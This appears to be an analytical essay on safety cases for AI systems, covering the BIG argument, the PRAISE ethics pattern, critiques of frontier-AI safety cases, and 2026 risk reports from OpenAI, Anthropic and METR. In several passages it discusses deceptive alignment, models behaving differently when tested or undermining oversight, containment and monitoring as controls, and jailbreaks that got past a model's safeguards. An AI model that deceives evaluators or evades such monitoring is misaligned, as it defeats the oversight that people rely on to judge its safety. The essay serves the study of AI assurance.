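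The authors call this idea speculative. A deviation is a departure from what a system should do, and what it should do is much easier to state for a car than for a general-purpose model. The analysis would also be too much work to do by hand, so they suggest using software that inserts simulated faults, and perhaps general-purpose models that search for new kinds of failure. The common cause problem would arise again if those models shared the weaknesses they were looking for.

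Some upstream concerns don't fit a HAZOP, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). McDermid and colleagues compare these to what aviation engineers call "particular risks", such as an engine burst that cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. They would give such risks to national AI regulators, who could consider, for example, what happens if the booking systems for every form of transport fail at once. Existing regulators would keep their own fields, so the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency would still oversee an AI system that plans ships' voyages.

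### The four modules of the BIG argument

The BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues published in March 2025, puts upstream and downstream safety into one safety case. BIG stands for balanced (it weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (it connects social, ethical and technical reasoning) and grounded (it builds on established safety practice). The BIG argument is a GSN argument pattern made of modules, each containing an argument that supports another.

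The ethics module is at the top. One or more system modules support it, and one or more model modules support each system module. A model module may cover a purpose-specific or a general-purpose model. An optional link joins the two kinds of model module, because developers often build a purpose-specific model from a general-purpose one. For example, if a hospital adapted a language model to summarise patients' notes, the general-purpose module would cover the original model's capabilities and safeguards, and the purpose-specific module would cover the accuracy of the summaries. The system module would cover how doctors use the summaries, and the ethics module would cover whether patients are treated fairly.

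Habli and colleagues emphasize traceability between the modules most. In the sepsis study, for example, someone who wonders why the training formula contains the number 0.75 can trace the argument up to the patient's blood pressure. An engineer who wants to change the number can see which safety claims depend on it.

#### Who benefits and who bears the risk

The ethics module uses a pattern called PRAISE, which Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) set out in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. It borrows four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute benefits and burdens justly. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others. Under PRAISE, using a system is ethically acceptable if none of the groups it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

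Porter and colleagues work through an imaginary robo-taxi service in a part of a city five miles wide. Its developers list who benefits, who bears the remaining risks, and whose autonomy the service limits. A shortened version of the first two lists might look like this:

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, stress, loss of privacy |
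| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, loss of privacy, worse detection of people unlike those in the training data |
| Human taxi drivers | None, unless someone provides them | Loss of work |
| Operator | Income | Legal and financial costs |

The service is ruled out as it stands because the taxi drivers would bear only risk, which no group may do. The operator or the city could offer the drivers retraining or other jobs. Porter and colleagues assume that deployment would be unacceptable if nobody can correct such an imbalance. The developers also have to show that the service doesn't entrench existing inequalities, for instance by being inaccessible to disabled passengers.

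A group of specialists and affected people, or representatives they trust, then weighs the remaining trade-offs through reflective equilibrium. They move back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, adjusting the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. The richest participants could easily dominate these discussions. One remedy, from the philosopher John Rawls, is for everyone to reason as if they didn't know which group they belonged to.

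PRAISE makes it hard to hide a group that loses out, but it doesn't determine how much risk is tolerable. Porter and colleagues say that how to measure benefits and where to set thresholds for harms such as lost privacy are open questions. The method also depends on knowing who is affected, which is manageable for taxis in one part of a city. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so there is no comparable list of affected groups.

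#### From the ward to the model

The system module builds on SACE and covers how the whole system behaves inside and outside its operating context. Habli and colleagues attach a confidence argument to the list of hazards, since a missing hazard would undermine everything that depends on the list. One of their examples is giving drugs by drip in intensive care. The written procedure requires a prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may write it after telling a nurse to start the drip. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

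Engineers can also use this module to protect people from a model's mistakes. They might limit the commands an AI component sends to a drone's propellers, or switch to conventional software when the component performs badly. This is harder with an image classifier, because there is usually no correct answer to compare its output with during operation.

The purpose-specific module follows AMLAS. For the general-purpose module, Habli and colleagues recast Clymer and colleagues' four types of argument as a GSN pattern. Clymer's team had already used GSN to break down the claim that a system won't cause a catastrophe. The new pattern starts from the claim that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". For each capability, developers argue either that it can't cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Trustworthy behaviour counts as a control built into the model,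 and AI advisers as an external one.

The four types are now options for each capability, whereas Clymer and colleagues had arranged them mainly as a progression. Developers must also define "unacceptable outcomes" and "credible AI advisors", which gives reviewers specific definitions to challenge. But the new arrangement adds no evidence that an adviser is credible, and the common cause problem remains.

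This is the least developed of the four modules. Its one example is a test of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the UK and US government AI safety institutes. The testers found that jailbreaks could get the model to help with potentially harmful requests despite its safeguards. None of the paper's eight examples follows a single system through all four modules. The paper calls urgently for case studies and notes that safety arguments for frontier AI models have not yet had independent scrutiny. The University of York's guidance page, *The BIG Argument*, is less cautious and says the approach "enables and supports the safe deployment of frontier AI models".

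### Two concessions

Habli and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model can't cause harm on its own. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon, for example, becomes dangerous when someone has the intention and resources to make one. But they concede that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during testing or undermining human oversight, are "concerning regardless of the specific context". They wouldn't call these capabilities safe or unsafe, but they think developers should establish with high confidence that a model doesn't have them. They also think engineers should assess the safety risk as soon as someone has settled on a use for the model.

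This concession matters because downstream safety cases rely on tests. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, the evidence could be misleading in every safety case that depends on that model. Detailed knowledge of the hospital or road where the model is used would not solve this, so upstream work is necessary even for someone who cares only about downstream safety.

The second concession concerns design. Traditional engineers try to remove hazards while designing a system, which works better and costs less than adding protection later. Habli and colleagues write that, given how companies develop frontier models, this is "perhaps one of the hardest objectives to achieve". Companies gain confidence in these models largely by testing them after training and correcting the faults they find.

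They suggest designing safety into the way people use the model. A hospital could let a language model suggest a morphine dose while the syringe pump still blocks any rate above the limit. That would protect the hospital's patients, but it would not stop someone elsewhere from using the same model to plan an attack. In *What's Your Context* (December 2025), Feakins, Habli and Morgan set out problems still open for engineers who put closed-source general-purpose models into safety-critical systems. They noted that these models can be too complex for established methods to handle.

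### Existential risk and the meaning of "safety"

In one sentence of *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli criticises "an unhealthy fixation on existential threats", "sci-fi hubris" and the "deliberate downplaying of real and pressing safety concerns". He also accepts in the introduction that uncontrolled use of powerful models could have catastrophic consequences, though quoting only the first two phrases can make him sound dismissive of the people who worry most about advanced AI.

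The BIG paper, which he wrote with six others, is warmer in tone. It calls work on large-scale risks from language models "significant and essential". Its only criticism is that this work has not been connected to the immediate harms of putting such models into products and services. The two positions are compatible if Habli's complaint is about the balance of attention. He returned to safety cases for the most advanced models with Feakins and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

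Part of the disagreement is over what "safety" means. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) keeps to the traditional usage, in which safety concerns harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns harm its surroundings may do to it. It notes that AI researchers use "safety" for a much wider range of harms. In *AI Safety* (2024), Habli and McDermid asked whether safety engineers could realistically take on less tangible harms. In *Risk of What* (2025), Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, including Habli, then argued for widening the scope of safety beyond physical harm.

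In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) find that "AI safety" has widened beyond safety engineering's usual concern with health, property and the environment. It now covers new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk, and less severe harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing. They call this "concept creep", a term from psychology for the way words for harm gradually come to cover more. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child, and now includes milder acts and the behaviour of adults at work. Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the wider meaning of "AI safety" is progress.

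Fearnley and Habli see benefits in this broader view of safety. Engineers who consider more kinds of harm may notice how those harms interact, and they have to say in the safety case which harms they mean and why they gave some priority over others. But a field that takes on every problem can become overloaded. After the UK's 2023 AI summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Researchers have also split into factions over what belongs in the field, and companies can present general model improvements as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word "safety" stops being useful in practice.

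Fearnley and Habli treat existential risk as a new kind of harm, which is debatable. They point out that it includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value and meaning, as well as extinction, and this is a fair reason to call part of it new. But extinction is the most extreme physical harm possible, and death has always been a central concern of safety engineering. It differs from a plane crash in scale and in how speculative the estimates are, not in the kind of harm.

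## Habli's criticism of AI companies' safety cases, and the replies, 2026

While Habli and his colleagues were adapting safety cases to general-purpose models, AI companies and government researchers were developing their own. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopted the Defence Standard 00-56 definition of a safety case in 2024, and its researchers later wrote sketches and templates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety policies. These frontier safety cases concern the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

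In March 2026 Shaun Feakins and Habli, with Phillip Morgan of York Law School, published a critique of this work, which they call "alignment safety cases". People who write such cases usually justify the method by its record in other industries. Clymer and colleagues, for example, mention its use in six British industries, citing the review that Habli helped to write. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record comes from using a set of methods, so it doesn't support frontier AI work that borrows the name without using those methods.

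They want AI developers to keep using safety cases but adopt other industries' methods. The argument shows that frontier AI authors can't rely on those industries' experience while ignoring how they work. But Habli himself has called the evidence for safety cases poor, so the argument doesn't show that copying those industries would make AI safer.

### The focus on deployment

The main criticism is that frontier safety cases deal with the decision to release a finished model and neglect how developers built it. Clymer and colleagues wrote that they focused on deployment decisions, though they thought developers could adapt their framework to training decisions. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. Manufacturers do test how a bird strike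 affects a propeller, but such tests are one step among many.

For AI, the earlier steps might include removing information about weapons from the training data. Before anyone builds a new type of model, managers could also consider whether people would still be able to read its reasoning, as they currently can. The safety case would then continue through release until the developer withdraws the model.

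The aircraft comparison is weak for less capable models, but becomes more apt as models become more capable. Any airliner can kill its passengers, so its makers have to show how the design prevents that. A model that can't help anyone make a nerve agent doesn't pose that risk, however carelessly its developers built it. AISI made a similar point in 2024, when it said that capability evaluations were enough for existing models because they couldn't yet cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control.

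Habli's earlier work also complicates the charge. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, he, McDermid and Jia had written that industry focused on deployment decisions. If so, Clymer and colleagues copied industry fairly accurately. Leveson's complaint that companies often write safety cases after finishing the design supports the same conclusion. Feakins and his co-authors are right that the defence standard expects a safety case to run from the start of development to decommissioning, but they are comparing frontier safety cases with the best safety engineering practice.

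Some writers on frontier AI had already looked beyond deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* covers training as well as release, and Buhl and her co-authors call for research on when developers should update a safety case afterwards. In *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI discuss steps during development and propose components such as a "pretraining safety case".

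Feakins and colleagues acknowledge both papers but find the treatment thin, and they object that separate components would break up a connected process. This objection is hard to reconcile with the BIG argument, which also consists of modules. Separating the components matters less than whether someone traces the links between them.

Feakins and his co-authors are more persuasive about organisations. They say Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for less capable systems, and they think the opposite is more likely. The less a developer can learn by inspecting a model, the more it depends on its staff to notice and report warning signs.

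### Claims, evidence and hazards

The second criticism is that some frontier safety cases connect claims to evidence without an argument. The example is a template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks. The template supports one of its claims, that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", directly with evidence.

If a model fails all 40 hacking tasks in a test, concluding that it poses "no risk" also requires that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the model performed as well as it could, and that attackers can't improve it with better tools. Even then, 40 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

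GSN does allow a claim to rest directly on evidence. In the syringe pump argument, the claim that the pump refuses excessive rates rests directly on test results, which works because the claim is narrow. The cyber claim is far too broad for its evidence, and that is a more serious fault than a missing box in a diagram. The cyber claim is only one example, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

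Safety engineers normally begin by identifying hazards. The third charge from Feakins and colleagues is that it is unclear which hazards a frontier safety case should cover or who should choose them. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, which they define as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards something other than what they intended, becomes a hazard only when the possible damage reaches billions of dollars.

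Every safety case needs a limited scope, and concentrating on catastrophes is reasonable. But a fault that could cause a catastrophe may first appear in small incidents. For instance, the sepsis model's abrupt dose changes came from a reward that left out something doctors took for granted. A developer who records such faults only above a high threshold of severity could miss the early warnings.

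### Methods to carry over

One remedy is a hazard log, a running record of hazards that managers can link to the actions meant to reduce them. It would also show which hazards still need work. AI developers already publish much of the information needed for a log in evaluations, blog posts and system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards.

Feakins and colleagues would also carry over the way engineering projects handle residual risk. If engineers can't eliminate a hazard, they make the harm less likely or less severe. A designated risk owner then decides whether to accept the risk that remains or spend more on reducing it.

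Their example is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which comes from training data too vast to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback, which makes it less likely to give harmful answers. Because this is unreliable, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner may then accept a side effect of the human feedback, which is that the model is more likely to tell users what they want to hear. That decision is easier than deciding how much of the weapons risk itself to accept, which the example leaves open.

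For such decisions, British safety law requires owners to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means they may stop only when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths over a plant's life, and the owner values preventing one death at £2 million. The benefit is then worth £20,000. The owner could hardly refuse to spend £30,000 on the safeguard, but £2 million would be grossly disproportionate.

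Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe from AI seems infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. They say ALARP eases this problem, but it is hard to see how. If the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of making it slightly less likely, and no cost could be disproportionate to that benefit.

Counting only the eight billion people now alive would make the sum finite. At the same £2 million per life, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, a benefit worth £16 million. But nobody can measure so small a change in the risk from an AI model. The owner would also be deciding for people who never agreed to bear the risk. PRAISE, the ethics pattern in the BIG argument, is meant to prevent this.

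Feakins and his co-authors themselves doubt that many quantitative methods will transfer. They are particularly sceptical of formal methods, which use mathematical proof, because engineers already questioned whether these were practical for much simpler software. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied an established assurance method to a cyber inability argument. They similarly found it hard to put a figure on confidence, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. Their paper is also evidence that some work on frontier safety cases does use the older field's methods.

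### Missing standards

Engineers in established industries can often avoid such calculations by following recognised good practice. A car maker, for example, can use the integrity levels in ISO 26262, which set stricter requirements for functions whose failure would be more dangerous. Feakins and colleagues say that frontier AI has no comparable standards that developers could use to derive specific safety requirements, and they consider this one of the biggest obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI.

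The nearest equivalents are the capability levels at which Anthropic and Google DeepMind require stronger safeguards. But the companies set these levels in their own voluntary policies, so a developer that misses a target can change it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, draws on emerging standards such as ISO 42001. That standard sets out how an organisation should manage AI, but a company could follow it without learning how often a safeguard may fail. OpenAI has also said it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards.

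### An example in GSN

To show what they want, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety argument about two dangers. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. At the level of its main claims, the argument runs as follows:

- Top goal: the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
- Strategy: argue over each hazardous event that the developers have identified.
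  - Deceptive alignment: the developers control it during development, at deployment and after deployment.
  - CBRN capabilities: the developers control these through the same three stages.

Each claim about a stage is linked to evidence. The example is an illustration, not a safety case for a real system. Its evidence comes from published research by OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so the example doesn't describe any one model. Its authors say it covers only two of many possible hazards.

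The division into stages is most useful for assessing deceptive alignment. A deceptive model might pass every test before release, so a reviewer would also want to know how developers trained it and what they found when monitoring it later. That evidence could be misleading too, but the model would have to deceive people in more than one setting.

The example also has some of the faults that its authors criticise. Taken literally, the top goal is that no catastrophe will happen, whereas a safety case normally claims acceptable safety. They define a hazardous event as one that can cause harm. Someone using the model to make a nerve agent would be such an event, but a capability isn't. The difference affects the analysis because engineers can try to estimate how often an event will happen, while a test for a capability mainly shows whether a model has it.

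### Risk cases and the effect on reasoning

McDermid, Jia and Habli had welcomed Clymer and colleagues' idea that regulators should also hear a "risk case" against the system, but Feakins and colleagues oppose it. They write that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. They don't cite Habli's earlier paper or explain the change of view.

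The history is a weak reason to reject the newer proposal. A ministry may sensibly decide not to replace safety cases with risk cases, but that has little bearing on whether a regulator should consider both. Considering both would help counter confirmation bias.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that developers should publish risk reports rather than safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People writing a safety case set out to support a conclusion they already hope is true, while a risk report lets them ask how large the risk is and publish an unwelcome answer.

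Feakins and his co-authors reply that Greenblatt is repeating an old criticism of "paper safety", safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They say that in a good safety case, engineers collect evidence about risks throughout development. This answers the complaint about evidence but not the one about reasoning, because engineers who have spent three years on a system may be even more reluctant to find it unsafe than someone who writes the case in the final month.

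Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that outside groups can usefully evaluate safety cases, but that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants investigators to form their own hypotheses, look for evidence in many ways and publish as much of it as possible. She expects shared standards to depend on this work. If she is right, developers can't make up for the lack of standards just by borrowing the format of a car or aircraft standard.

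### OpenAI's and Anthropic's practice

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, partly answers the criticism about deployment. The company says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which models act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

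OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. It sets out several layers of controls and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. During research the company relies mainly on containment. It then tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour while staff use it, and after release it adds protection against misuse.

These stages resemble those in the GSN example. But containment only limits what a badly behaved model can do, and does not improve the model's behavior. It therefore falls short of the standard implied by the comparison with aircraft, because aircraft engineers try to eliminate dangers through design.

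Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. One claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which serves as a confidence argument for the hazard analysis. A sub-claim concerns whether the models' training processes could have produced hidden misalignment, so the company argues partly from how it built the models.

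Another claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It rests on four sub-claims, each rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. For example, if the chance starts at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and each reason divides the odds by three, four independent reasons would bring the chance down to about 0.3%. If the four share a weakness and count as only two independent reasons, the chance would be about 2.7%. One possible shared weakness is that models may recognise when someone is testing them, and Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

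The report also includes a review of the assessment, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. A reader who relies on this review may run into the common cause problem that McDermid, Jia and Habli saw in AI advisers.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low". This gives some support to Greenblatt's preference for risk reports, because a company can publish such a change more easily when it doesn't have to defend a fixed claim of safety.

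Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then reviewed the misalignment section for the evaluation group METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

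The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, they accepted the report's conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it, which is easier to do when a company has written its argument out claim by claim. The part of the argument they accepted is close to an inability argument, so it will weaken as models improve.

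METR had made a similar criticism earlier in the year in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition. The reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. For their review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, they had access to extensive non-public data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
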